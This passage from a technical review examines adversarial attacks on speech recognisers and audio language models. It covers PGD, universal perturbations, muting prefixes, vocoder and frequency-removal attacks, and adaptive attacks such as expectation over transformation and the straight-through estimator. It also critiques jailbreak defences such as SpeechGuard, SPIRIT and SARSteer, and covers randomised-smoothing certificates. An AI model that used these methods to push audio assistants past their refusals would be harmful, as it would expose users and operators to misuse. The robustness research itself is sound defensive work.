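| DeepSpeech 2 | 46.4% | 97.5% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, trained on noise | 30.1% | 87.5% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
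| Espresso | 7.9% | 22.6% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, trained on noise | 6.1% | 18.1% | 99.7% | 12.6% |

PGD at 0.001 barely raises the noise-trained Espresso model's error rate above the 5.6% it has on clean speech, but the psychoacoustic attack ruins its transcripts and mostly produces the attacker's phrase. This apparent counterexample may have more to do with loudness than with masking. The psychoacoustic attack could make far larger changes than PGD at 0.001, and Żelasko and colleagues describe its perturbations for Espresso as high in magnitude. PGD also breaks the model when its limit is raised to 0.1, where the error rate reaches 81%.

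Neither paper attacks a PGD-trained recogniser, so these results do not show whether PGD training would stop a psychoacoustic attack.

### One perturbation for many recordings

A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that an attacker adds to many recordings. The attacker chooses it to maximise the average loss over a training set. If it has the same budget as PGD, it is already in PGD's allowed set for every recording, and

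$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x+\delta)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average loss that a perfect PGD search would reach by choosing a new perturbation for each recording. Reusing one perturbation makes an attack more practical, but no stronger than a perfect search within the same ball. A universal attack can succeed against a model that passed a PGD test only if it has a larger budget, is optimized for a goal that PGD's loss does not cover, or finds a perturbation that PGD's search missed.

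*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* uses a larger budget and a different loss. The attack steers Qwen2-Audio with a single perturbation, meant to work on any recording, that makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a synthetic recording of the target command. The loss compares the directions of the two outputs frame by frame. Success rates, averaged over the test datasets, ranged from 73% to 93% depending on the command.

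The budget was 0.02 per sample, ten times the 0.002 that Jati and colleagues used to train their speaker identifier, so robustness to PGD at 0.002 does not imply robustness to this attack. For the five-second example, the SNR could be as low as 8 dB. The paper calls the noise subtle, but the noise exceeds the level that *WaveGuard* describes as fairly perceptible. PGD at 0.02 would search the set of perturbations that this attack allows, but Hussain and colleagues' results suggest that it might search poorly if it used only the loss on the reply. The experiments used the public version of Qwen2-Audio, so they do not show how a PGD-trained model would fare.

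### Predicting the next words

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech cannot run PGD on words that nobody has spoken yet. The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) instead transcribes the first few seconds and uses the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how the sentence will continue. A small network, trained beforehand, turns the audio and text into three seconds of noise for the next part of the recording.

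This attack does keep to an energy limit. Xie and colleagues scale the noise to an SNR of 20 dB, and they train the network to maximise the CTC loss of the correct transcript, which is also PGD's loss. They compared it with a universal perturbation and with 40 steps of PGD, which had access to the whole recording and the correct transcript. The target was an undefended Wav2Vec2 model with a clean word error rate of about 2%. These are the rates when the noise begins immediately after the speech that the attacker has heard:

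| Speech heard first | Network with predicted words | Network with actual words | Network with audio only | Universal | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% | 23.5% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 12.4% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that information from the language model makes up for the lack of future speech. This cannot explain why the attack beat PGD, which had more information. PGD's allowed set also included essentially every perturbation the network produced, since the measured SNRs were within 0.15 dB of the limit. A near-optimal search of that set would have reached at least as high a loss.

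More likely, PGD searched badly. It had 40 steps to find a perturbation for each recording, while the network had learned from about 28,500 recordings. The universal perturbation did about as well as PGD, which also suggests a poor search. Part of the gap could come from the loss, because a higher CTC loss does not always mean more wrong words.

The benefit of the predicted words is also hard to interpret. The network did worse with the actual words than with Llama's guesses, so its success doesn't seem to come from accurate predictions. With a half-second delay after one second of speech, the error rate fell from 35.6% to 16.3%, below the audio-only network's 19.6%.

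Xie and colleagues leave defences that adapt to the attack for future work. Their results give reason to distrust a 40-step PGD test, even for attacks that stay within its budget.

### A sound placed before the speech

Some attacks leave every sample of the speech unchanged. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, put a 0.64-second sound in front of a recording to make Whisper transcribe nothing. Whisper stops writing when it produces a special token that marks the end of the transcript, and the attack tries to make this the first token. With $p$ for the added sound and $p \oplus x_j$ for that sound followed by recording $x_j$, the attacker solves

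$$\max_{\|p\|_\infty \le 0.02}\ \sum_j \log P\big(\text{first token is the end token} \mid p \oplus x_j\big).$$

The optimisation clips the sound after each gradient step, as PGD does. For each of eight Whisper models, one such sound silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of new recordings, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. The recordings that the attack failed to silence tended to be long. With Whisper medium, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that a less audible sound keeps most of the effect on the smaller models.

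The attacked recording is longer than the original, so it lies outside any norm ball around the original. Cutting it to the original length does not make the two recordings close, because the speech in the attacked one starts 0.64 seconds later. If the delayed speech is uncorrelated with the original, the difference between them has about twice the energy of the original speech.

A fairer comparison is with the original preceded by 0.64 seconds of silence. The attack then changes only the 10,240 silent samples, by up to 0.02 each, which is ten times a PGD budget of 0.002. The l2 norm of the change is at most 2.0, compared with at most 0.57 for the PGD ball in the five-second example. PGD with a budget of 0.02 could find the same sound if the tester added the silence first, which an ordinary PGD test doesn't do.

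*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) extended the idea to 13 recognisers with sounds about a second long. One version, which adds a chosen phrase to the start of the transcript and leaves the rest nearly intact, worked 97.6% of the time on average. Another, which replaces the whole transcript, worked 93.4% of the time. They tested replacement only on models with a decoder, because there the added sound can influence every later token, while in a CTC model its effect stays more local.

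A third version aims only to cause errors. Sounds optimized to raise the loss on the transcript worked poorly on new recordings, so Liu and colleagues instead pushed the encoder's output away from its output for clean speech. The average word error rate was 118%. For the six Whisper models it was between 99.7% and 103.4%, about what an empty transcript would give, so the sounds may have made these models transcribe nothing.

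These experiments used undefended models, but Liao and colleagues also tested a muting sound on adversarially trained copies of Whisper-small. The sound raised the original model's word error rate to 99.5%, while the trained copies stayed at about 6%, close to their rate on clean speech. Adversarial training may therefore help against this attack, even though the sound is outside an ordinary PGD norm ball.

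The test was weak because Liao and colleagues optimised the sound on the original model and replayed it to the trained copies. Raina and colleagues had already found that a muting sound made for one Whisper model is unlikely to work on another. An attacker with access to a trained copy would optimise a new sound for it, and neither *Muting Whisper* nor *GhostPrefix* tests that attack.

### Speech rebuilt from altered features

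Liao and colleagues' own attack changes features of the speech and then turns them back into sound. WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder, converts the recording $x$ into a grid of features $E(x)$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the grid, and a vocoder $V$, a network that produces sound from features, generates the new recording:

$$x' = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|_2.$$

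The attack takes 50 gradient steps to raise an undefended Whisper-small's loss on the correct transcript. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in features between frames and unusual energy above 6,000 Hz.

This set is also a ball, but in feature space. The vocoder regenerates every sample, so even with $\delta = 0$ the result may not closely match the original waveform. Shifting a tone of amplitude 0.1 by a quarter of a cycle makes no audible difference, but it changes some samples by 0.14, or 70 times a budget of 0.002. A shift of just over one degree is enough to reach that limit.

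Liao and colleagues replayed the attacked recordings to four copies of Whisper-small, each trained with a different form of adversarial training. The table gives word error rates on English speech, and its last column shows the range over the four copies.

| Attack, made on the original model | Original model | Adversarially trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
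| FGSM repeated with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| The same with variance tuning | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% |
| Vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

The trained copies withstand replayed PGD but fail badly under the replayed vocoder attack. The pattern is the same for Mandarin speech, with character error rates of about 15 to 17% under PGD and 66% under the vocoder attack. The vocoder itself causes few errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the attack loss, the word error rate was only 6.6%. People understood the attacked speech, transcribing it with a word error rate of 5.5%.

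The attacks' limits cannot be compared by size, so Liao and colleagues chose each attack's settings by how much it damaged the original model, while requiring minimum scores for sound quality. The vocoder attack scored higher than PGD on all three quality measures. In a listening test with ten volunteers, 86% of the attacked clips were indistinguishable from the originals. The vocoder attack's success on the trained copies therefore does not seem to come from making the audio sound worse.

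It is less clear that the trained copies are robust to PGD, because PGD never used their gradients. Nafez and colleagues trained a recogniser on noise from the public model, and it failed when PGD used the recogniser's own gradients. Liao and colleagues' copies could have the same weakness.

Even among attacks on the waveform, repeated FGSM with momentum caused nearly twice as many errors on the trained copies as replayed PGD, with the same budget (0.02) and number of steps. PGD was also fairly weak on the original model. By comparison, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, measured a word error rate of 96% on the smaller Whisper base at the same budget, using 100 steps.

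Part of the gap may also come from how well each attack transfers between models. The vocoder attack works unusually well on models it was not made for, with word error rates of 53% on Whisper large and about 40% on two CTC recognisers. The PGD recordings might have failed on the adversarially trained copies partly because the weights had changed. But Nafez and colleagues found that PGD noise still ruins the transcripts of recognisers given only ordinary fine-tuning, so adversarial training probably provided some protection.

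The experiment shows that robustness to PGD noise generated using another model's gradients does not carry over to a vocoder attack generated using the same model's gradients. Running both attacks on each trained copy using its own gradients would show whether white-box robustness carries over.

### Removing frequencies instead of adding noise

The Kenansville attack uses no gradients and provides a check on PGD. It deletes the weakest frequencies in a recording, so the change $\delta$ is the removed sound with its sign reversed. The attacker sets the size of $\delta$ by choosing a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

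At an SNR of 20 dB, this change has an l2 norm of 1.4 in the five-second example, so it is too large for an l-infinity ball of radius 0.002 but fits in the l2 ball for 20 dB. If PGD can use any change in that l2 ball and searches it well, it should do at least as much damage as Kenansville.

The *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* from Armory, a software platform for testing defences against adversarial attacks, compares the two attacks on DeepSpeech 2. The defence, which the page does not name, raises the word error rate on clean speech from 10% to 13%.

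| SNR | Kenansville, no defence | Kenansville, defended | Untargeted PGD, no defence | Untargeted PGD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 27% | 36% | 46% | 53% |
| 30 dB | 11% | 17% | 46% | 50% |
| 40 dB | 10% | 13% | 33% | 36% |

PGD does more damage than Kenansville in every comparison, so these results show no sign that useless gradients limit PGD. But PGD causes the same error rate on the undefended model at 20 dB as at 30 dB, although the larger budget allows about three times the amplitude. The search probably used the extra amplitude poorly.

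The defence makes the recogniser slightly worse under both attacks. In a separate Armory test, which may use a different defence, targeted PGD was meant to make the transcript contradict what the speaker said. At 30 dB, the attack succeeded on 95% of recordings without that test's defence and 79% with it. A defence can therefore look harmful in an untargeted test and helpful in a targeted one.

Armory also ran Qin and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack, but only on the undefended recogniser because the attack and the defence were incompatible. The error rate fell from 63% to 11% as first-stage steps rose from 100 to 400. It was presumably measured against the target phrase, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

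The defended recogniser fails under PGD, so these results cannot show how a PGD-robust recogniser would fare against Kenansville. Olivier and Raj also tested Kenansville, but only on undefended recognisers.

### Can PGD training help outside the ball?

PGD training might still protect a model from attacks that leave the norm ball. It makes the model's output change less when the input changes, and this smoothness may extend beyond the perturbation size used in training. Suppose a speaker identifier's margin for the correct speaker is 1, and the worst change of up to 0.002 per sample lowers it to 0.6. If the margin keeps falling at the same rate, no change smaller than 0.005 per sample causes an error.

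Joshi and colleagues' speaker study supports this argument when the changes are moderately larger, because PGD training at the largest budget gave some protection against the l2 attack. Training on random noise, another way to smooth a model, also made it harder for Żelasko and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack to produce its target. The effect was large for DeepSpeech 2 but small for Espresso, where the attack started with a much larger budget.

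The vocoder attack suggests that this protection has limits. Adversarial training lowered the word error rate under this attack by only 4 to 8 points, compared with more than 50 for replayed PGD. This fits the shifted-tone example, where an inaudible change is 70 times the PGD budget. A model that responds smoothly to small changes in each sample can still respond sharply to small changes in the features.

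Żelasko and colleagues warn that adversarial training can leave a model open to kinds of attack not used in training, and Prescott and colleagues make a similar point. If so, the remedy may be to train on a wider range of attacks. Mądry and colleagues' training objective works with any set of allowed perturbations, so the attack run during training could alter a sound placed before the speech, or alter the features fed to a vocoder. Liu and colleagues recommend training recognisers on many different added sounds, but they have not tested whether this stops an attacker who optimises a new one.

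## Defences judged by PGD, by adaptive attacks and by proof

Many speech defences keep the model's weights unchanged and add something else, such as random noise, a denoiser or a change to the network's internal activity. A PGD test of such a system means little unless the attack computes gradients through the added part. Several published tests appear to break this true-gradients condition. In one study, added noise cut the success rate of stored PGD recordings from 91% to 2.5%, but an attacker who took the noise into account succeeded 68% of the time, although with a much louder perturbation. Mathematical proofs avoid this problem because they cover every perturbation up to a certain size, but for speech that size is still tiny.

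### Replaying an attack or running it again

The easiest way to test a defence is to run PGD on the undefended model, save the perturbed recordings and play them to the defended system. The attacker chose these perturbations without the defence in place, so the test shows only whether they still work against it. For the defended system this is a transferred attack, even if the attacker had all the gradients of the undefended model. Transferred attacks can be much weaker than direct ones. One of Nafez and colleagues' recognisers made about three times as many errors under PGD on its own gradients as under noise made on the public model.

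An adaptive attack runs PGD on the whole system, defence included. Random defences make this harder because the gradient changes with every draw of the noise. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over several draws, a technique called expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_n\big[L(f(x+n), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(x+n_k), y\big),$$

where $n_1, \dots, n_K$ are separate draws of the defence's noise. Suppose the average gradient for one audio sample is 1, but the gradient from a single draw varies around 1 along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. A single gradient then has the right sign only 60% of the time. Averaging 16 of them reduces the standard deviation to 1, and the sign is right 84% of the time. Taking many small steps has a similar effect, because the errors partly cancel over the run.

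Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every sample to the nearest 0.001. The rounded value stays the same under a tiny change, so the gradient is zero and PGD does nothing. But raising a sample from 0.0102 to 0.0122 still raises its rounded value by 0.002. The attacker can therefore use the real rounding in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. This method, called the straight-through estimator, works well when the defence's output stays close to its input.

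Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used both techniques against their own defence, which adds noise and can then filter it out. On a version without the filter, averaging over 16 draws of the noise modestly raised the word error rate under PGD, from 29% to 34% at an SNR of 35 dB and from 66% to 70% at 20 dB. The attack without averaging was already run through the defence, so this comparison doesn't measure the usually larger gap between replaying existing adversarial examples and rerunning the attack against the defence.

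### Noise that stops stored attacks

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, measured that larger gap on a speech language model. They trained four such models to refuse harmful requests and tested them on 360 recordings. Their PGD attack lowered the loss on a reply that starts by agreeing to help, and stopped as soon as the model gave a harmful and relevant answer.

They left out the projection, but the attack took at most 100 steps of 0.00001, so no sample could move by more than 0.001. For the earlier five-second example, that limit keeps the SNR at 34 dB or above. The actual perturbations were much quieter, with average SNRs of 62 to 68 dB.

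The defence adds white noise to every recording before it reaches the model. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on questions that the model had originally handled safely.

| Model | No defence | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| S-FlanT5, pretrained on speech recognition | 90.9% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| S-Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

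Noise at 60 dB removed nearly all of the attack's success, even though it is about as quiet as the attack itself. For the two Mistral models, the remaining success rate was close to the rate for random noise with no attack, which led to a harmful answer in at least one of three tries on 2.7% and 5.0% of the questions.

The early stopping probably explains much of this. An attack that stops at its first success leaves a perturbation that only just works, so a small disturbance can undo it. If the boundary between refusing and complying were flat, noise would push such a recording back across it only about half the time. Noise pushed recordings back much more often than that, which suggests the successful perturbations lay in narrow pockets.

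Peri and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on the pretrained S-FlanT5 with the 24 dB noise in place, using steps ten times larger. It succeeded on 68.2% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for the stored examples. The average SNR of the attack fell from 60 dB without the defence to 10 dB with it, so the perturbation's amplitude was about 300 times larger. At 10 dB, the perturbation was much louder than the defence's noise.

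The defence therefore forced this attacker to make an obvious sound, which is useful protection if someone is listening. Other attackers might not need to be so loud. The larger steps make the perturbation grow faster, and Peri and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over several noise draws. They also stopped at 100 steps and acknowledge that a longer attack might succeed more often. Running projected PGD through the noise at fixed levels, such as 30 and 40 dB, would show how well the defence protects against quiet attacks.

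At 60 dB, the noise also lowered the share of helpful answers to ordinary questions from 79% to 70% for S-Mistral and from 81% to 73% for S-Mistral-FT.

### Does resisting a strong attacker cover weaker ones?

A defence can edit the network's internal activity instead of adding noise. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between a clean recording and its attacked version. They then tried setting those neurons' values to zero, adding a constant to them, and replacing them with the values from the clean recording.

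Their attack on Qwen2-Audio used up to 1,000 PGD steps and a budget of 0.05 per sample. This limit is loose, since it would allow noise as strong as the speech in the five-second example. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time. The table shows how often the model avoided a harmful answer under attack with each defence, and its word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings.

| Defence for Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answers avoided | Word error rate on clean speech |
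|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Denoiser | 99.2% | 3.4% |
| White noise, lowest level | 97.6% | 7.3% |
| Clean values for 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3% | 3.2% |
| Clean values for 20% of language-model neurons | 99.1% | 3.7% |
| Constant added to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100.0% | 85.9% |

The defence with the perfect score made the model almost useless for transcription. The scoring method looks for phrases that signal agreement or refusal, and Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge that it can count meaningless output as safe.

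The attacked recordings appear to be stored examples made against the undefended model. Without a defence, the model avoided harmful answers on 20.5% of them, the same share on which the original attack had failed. A plain denoiser and white noise did about as well as the new method on these recordings, so the test was easy to pass. In SpeechGuard, white noise also did very well against stored examples, but the adaptive attack then succeeded on most questions.

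The safety test also gave the defence the clean recording, but an operator who had that recording could simply play it to the model instead of the attacked one. For real use, Djanibekov and colleagues propose taking the replacement values from a denoised copy of the attacked audio. They tested this form of the defence for answer quality on ordinary recordings, but not for safety. The figures of up to 99% protection and almost no loss of quality therefore describe two different systems.

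Djanibekov and colleagues nevertheless argue that they do not need to test transferred attacks. They write that their attacker can compute gradients, and that defending against stronger attackers "implicitly ensures robustness against weaker attacks". But if the examples were stored, the attacker had only the undefended model's gradients, so the attack on the defended system was itself a transferred attack.

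The inference would be risky even if PGD had run through the defence, because having more information does not guarantee a better search. Habibi and colleagues' image classifier was more accurate against direct PGD than against adversarial images transferred from an ordinary network. A less capable attacker may also make changes outside PGD's allowed set.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested two defences on ten models. One defence barely affected Acoustic BoN (best-of-N), an attack that tries many random variations of a recording and, unlike PGD, needs no gradients. The attack's success rate was 45.8% without the defence and 44.1% with it.

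A fair test of SPIRIT would run PGD through the version with the denoiser. The attacker could hold the selected neurons fixed during each step and use the straight-through estimator if the denoiser gave no useful gradient. The defence might still do well, but its 99% result against stored examples is little evidence that it would.

### A PGD attack that did worse than no attack

PGD can also be a poor test because the attack itself fails. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends speech language models by steering them towards refusal. It measures how the network's activity changes when a refusal sentence follows a harmful spoken question, averaged over 100 questions. It then removes the part of this change that overlaps with the main patterns of activity on harmless questions, and adds the rest to the network's activity to make the model more likely to refuse.

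They tested Qwen2-Audio on 250 harmful questions. The table shows the share that it answered.

| Input | No defence | With SARSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged speech | 51.6% | 10.8% |
| PGD, budget 0.005 per sample | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 27.2% | 7.2% |

Unchanged recordings got answers to 129 of the 250 questions (51.6%), whereas recordings altered by PGD got answers to 61. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the perturbations making the speech harder to understand. That would be a reasonable explanation if the perturbations were random noise, but PGD is also allowed to leave a recording unchanged. An attack that aimed for harmful answers and kept the best recording it found would therefore have got answers to at least 51.6% of the questions.

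One possible cause is that PGD optimised the wrong objective. Lin and colleagues do not state which loss they used. If a model already complies, an untargeted attack that raises the loss of its normal reply would push it towards some other reply, which could be a refusal. The attack may also have had too few steps or an error in its code.

Whatever the cause, 6.0% under this attack is not evidence that SARSteer resists PGD. The fall from 51.6% to 10.8% on unchanged speech is better evidence that the defence works against ordinary requests. Lin and colleagues also tried an attack that rephrases the question before converting it to speech. This attack did work on another undefended model, Kimi-Audio, where it succeeded on 58% of 50 questions. The defence reduced that to 10%.

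Testing SARSteer properly would be easy, because adding a fixed vector does not block gradients. An evaluator could run PGD directly through the steered model, with a loss that rewards compliance. Comparing the results with those for unchanged speech and for random noise of the same size would catch the kind of failure shown in the table.

### Noise in the mel spectrogram

Mehlman and colleagues ran a more demanding test on speech recognition. Their defence converts the recording to a mel spectrogram, adds noise to it and rebuilds the sound with a neural network called melGAN. This is meant to keep the speech and remove much of the attack. They compared this defence with adding white noise to the waveform at 15 dB and averaging the recogniser's character probabilities over five noisy copies. The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech 2.

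| Defence | No attack | PGD, l2 budget 1.5 | PGD, 0.01 per sample | Carlini-Wagner: error against the true text | Carlini-Wagner: error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 87.9% | 115.4% | 106.3% | 66.7% |
| Waveform noise, five copies | 15.7% | 70.6% | 93.3% | 43.8% | 100.0% |
| melGAN | 14.8% | 84.2% | 104.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| melGAN with spectrogram noise | 16.0% | 52.4% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 105.6% |

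The best defence depends on the attack. Spectrogram noise gives lower error rates than waveform noise under both PGD attacks in the table, but a higher error rate under Carlini-Wagner.

Mehlman and colleagues take the Carlini-Wagner results as a sign that their defence generalises well, but the attack was weak. Even without a defence, its word error rate against the target text was 66.7%, so it usually failed to produce the chosen transcript. Olivier and Raj's Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended DeepSpeech 2 reached 0% on the same measure.

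Averaging gradients over five noise draws raised the error rate of the spectrogram defence from 52.4% to 63.3% under the l2 attack. This is still well below the undefended recogniser's 87.9%, so the defence provides some real protection. Running the attack for 250 or 500 steps instead of 100 made little difference. Averaging over more than five draws might have raised the error rate further, but no such results are reported.

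The defence without averaging beat the waveform noise by 18 points under this attack. Under the adaptive attack, its error rate was only 7 points lower than the 70.6% for waveform noise. Even that comparison may be unfair, because no averaged attack on the waveform noise is reported.

Another result may be due more to useless gradients than to robustness. When Mehlman and colleagues rebuilt the sound with a different network, waveGAN, the error rate under the l2 attack was 39.2% even with no added noise. They suggest that waveGAN's own random input makes the gradient vary at each step. If so, averaging the gradients might remove much of waveGAN's advantage, but they report the averaged attack only for melGAN.

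They also tried equal noise at all frequencies, instead of putting more where PGD perturbations tend to be strongest, as they normally do. The melGAN defence then had an error rate of 64.0% under the l2 attack but only 25.8% under the per-sample attack. The per-sample attack does more damage than the l2 attack to the undefended recogniser, so it may have searched poorly for perturbations when the noise was spread evenly.

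### What randomised smoothing proves

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the input, but it comes with a proof. For a classifier $f$, such as a speaker identifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+n) = k\big], \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In words, the system adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every audio sample, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, state the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an l2 norm below

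$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99.

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits the facts. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies of a recording get the answer "speaker A". The other 1% could lie anywhere, but they help an attacker most if they all lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. Moving the recording by $2.33\sigma$ towards that boundary puts it on the boundary, where half the noisy copies get another answer. No smaller move can change the majority answer of any classifier that answers "speaker A" for 99% of the original noisy copies.

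With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a probability of 0.99, the radius is $0.01 \times 2.33 \approx 0.023$. The five-second example has 80,000 samples, so a perturbation within this radius that changes every sample equally can change each by at most $0.023/\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 0.00008$, or about 3 units on the 16-bit scale. The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

| Noise added by the defence | SNR of that noise | Top-class probability | Certified radius | SNR at the radius | Guaranteed change per sample |
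|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 dB | 0.90 | 0.013 | 61 dB | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 14 dB | 0.99 | 0.023 | 56 dB | 0.00008 |
| 0.01 | 14 dB | 0.999 | 0.031 | 53 dB | 0.00011 |
| 0.05 | 0 dB | 0.99 | 0.116 | 42 dB | 0.0004 |
| 0.24 | −14 dB | 0.99 | 0.57 | 28 dB | 0.002 |

To cover the PGD budget that Jati and colleagues used for speaker identification (last row), the classifier would have to give the right answer 99% of the time in noise almost five times as strong as the speech.

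The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner, attacks without gradients and attacks not yet invented. It does not depend on how well anyone searched or whether the gradients were useful, so two of the four conditions no longer apply. The other two still do, because the certificate covers only changes inside the l2 ball and only attacks that aim to change the classifier's answer. It does not protect against a loud sound placed before the speech, for example.

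Joshi and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to speaker recognition and found that it also works well against l-infinity attacks, although they note that the certificate holds only for the l2 norm. The theorem still covers very small l-infinity changes, up to the size in the last column of the table. Any evidence of robustness to larger changes comes only from testing.

Some methods add noise to the input, as randomised smoothing does, but do not prove robustness. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a multimodal model on an input and nine noisy copies of it, groups the ten replies by meaning and returns one from the larger group. It does not calculate a certified radius. The experiments use only images, with an adversarial image prepared in advance, and the paper reports no adaptive attack. On one model, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 24%, but like any result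 from stored examples, this does not show how well the defence would resist an attack adapted to it.

### Certificates for real recordings

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so a tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. This gives the certificate a small chance of being wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the trade-off between the number of copies and two kinds of error, wrongly calling an input robust and wrongly calling it not robust, and names the time sampling takes as the method's main weakness. Floating-point rounding can also break the proof. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that receives false certificates for this reason, and proposes a corrected method.

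Park and colleagues calculated certificates for a network that recognises spoken keywords in one-second clips. They used 10,000 noisy copies per clip and allowed an error probability of 0.001. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed classifier was correct with a radius above zero on 92.7% of clips. The median radius was 0.032. A perturbation of that size is 72 dB below the speech, only slightly louder than the error from rounding speech at the example's level to 16-bit integers.

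The number of copies limited this radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that its probability is at least 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed $3.2\sigma$. Every median radius that Park and colleagues report for smoothing the waveform equals this maximum. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the limit only to about $4.3\sigma$.

More noise would probably give larger certified radii than those reported. The reported figures imply that Park and colleagues scaled each clip to a root-mean-square level of 1, twenty times the level in the five-second example. Even their loudest noise, with $\sigma = 0.02$, was therefore 34 dB below the speech. The keyword network was about as accurate with this noise as with noise an eighth as strong, so it could probably tolerate more.

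When Park and colleagues added the noise to the spectrogram, they got a higher certified accuracy on environmental sounds, 68.4% compared with 65.5%. But the certificate then covers changes to the spectrogram, and no simple formula converts these into changes to the sound. Zaatiti and colleagues' PGD test has the same problem, because it apparently perturbed the encoder's output instead of the recording.

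If software clips the noisy audio to the range from −1 to 1, the certificate is still valid, but it covers the classifier and the clipping together, so it no longer applies if an operator removes the clipping. With recordings this loud, clipping changed the speech itself, and the share of keyword recordings with a certificate fell from 92.3% to 80.1%.

### Why transcripts are harder

The theorem applies only if one answer has a probability above one half. A speaker identifier with 251 speakers can meet this condition, but a speech recogniser has a practically unlimited number of possible transcripts. Olivier and Raj found that with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models.

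They solve this in theory by turning the transcript into a yes-or-no question. They pick a reference sentence $s$, such as the system's own output, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy of the audio has a word error rate below some limit $k$ relative to $s$. If the answer is yes with probability $p$ above one half, it remains yes more than half the time after any change to the audio with an l2 norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

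For example, suppose the system gives a ten-word transcript of a recording, and 99% of noisy copies of the recording give transcripts that differ from it by at most one word. With $\sigma = 0.01$, no change to the recording smaller than 0.023 can make more than half of the noisy copies differ by two or more words. This guarantees that the output is stable but not that it is correct, since the ten-word transcript may be wrong. The guarantee applies to transcripts of single noisy copies and does not automatically cover a transcript that the system assembles from several of them.

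Olivier and Raj did not calculate any such certificates. They would have needed tens of thousands of passes through a large recogniser for each sentence, which they considered infeasible.

### Sequential smoothing under attack

Olivier and Raj therefore tested their defence by attacking it. The defence transcribes 16 noisy copies of the input and combines the transcripts with ROVER, a program that aligns them and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose three copies give "turn the light on", "turn a light on" and "turn the lights on". No sentence has a majority, but voting word by word gives "turn the light on".

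Either the recogniser was fine-tuned on noisy speech, or a filter removed some of the noise before transcription. The attacks were adaptive and averaged gradients over 16 noise draws for every system that adds noise. The table gives word error rates, capped at 100%, for DeepSpeech 2 on 100 recordings. The last column gives the SNR at which the Carlini-Wagner attack reached its target, so a lower figure means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

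| Defence | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 15 dB | Carlini-Wagner SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
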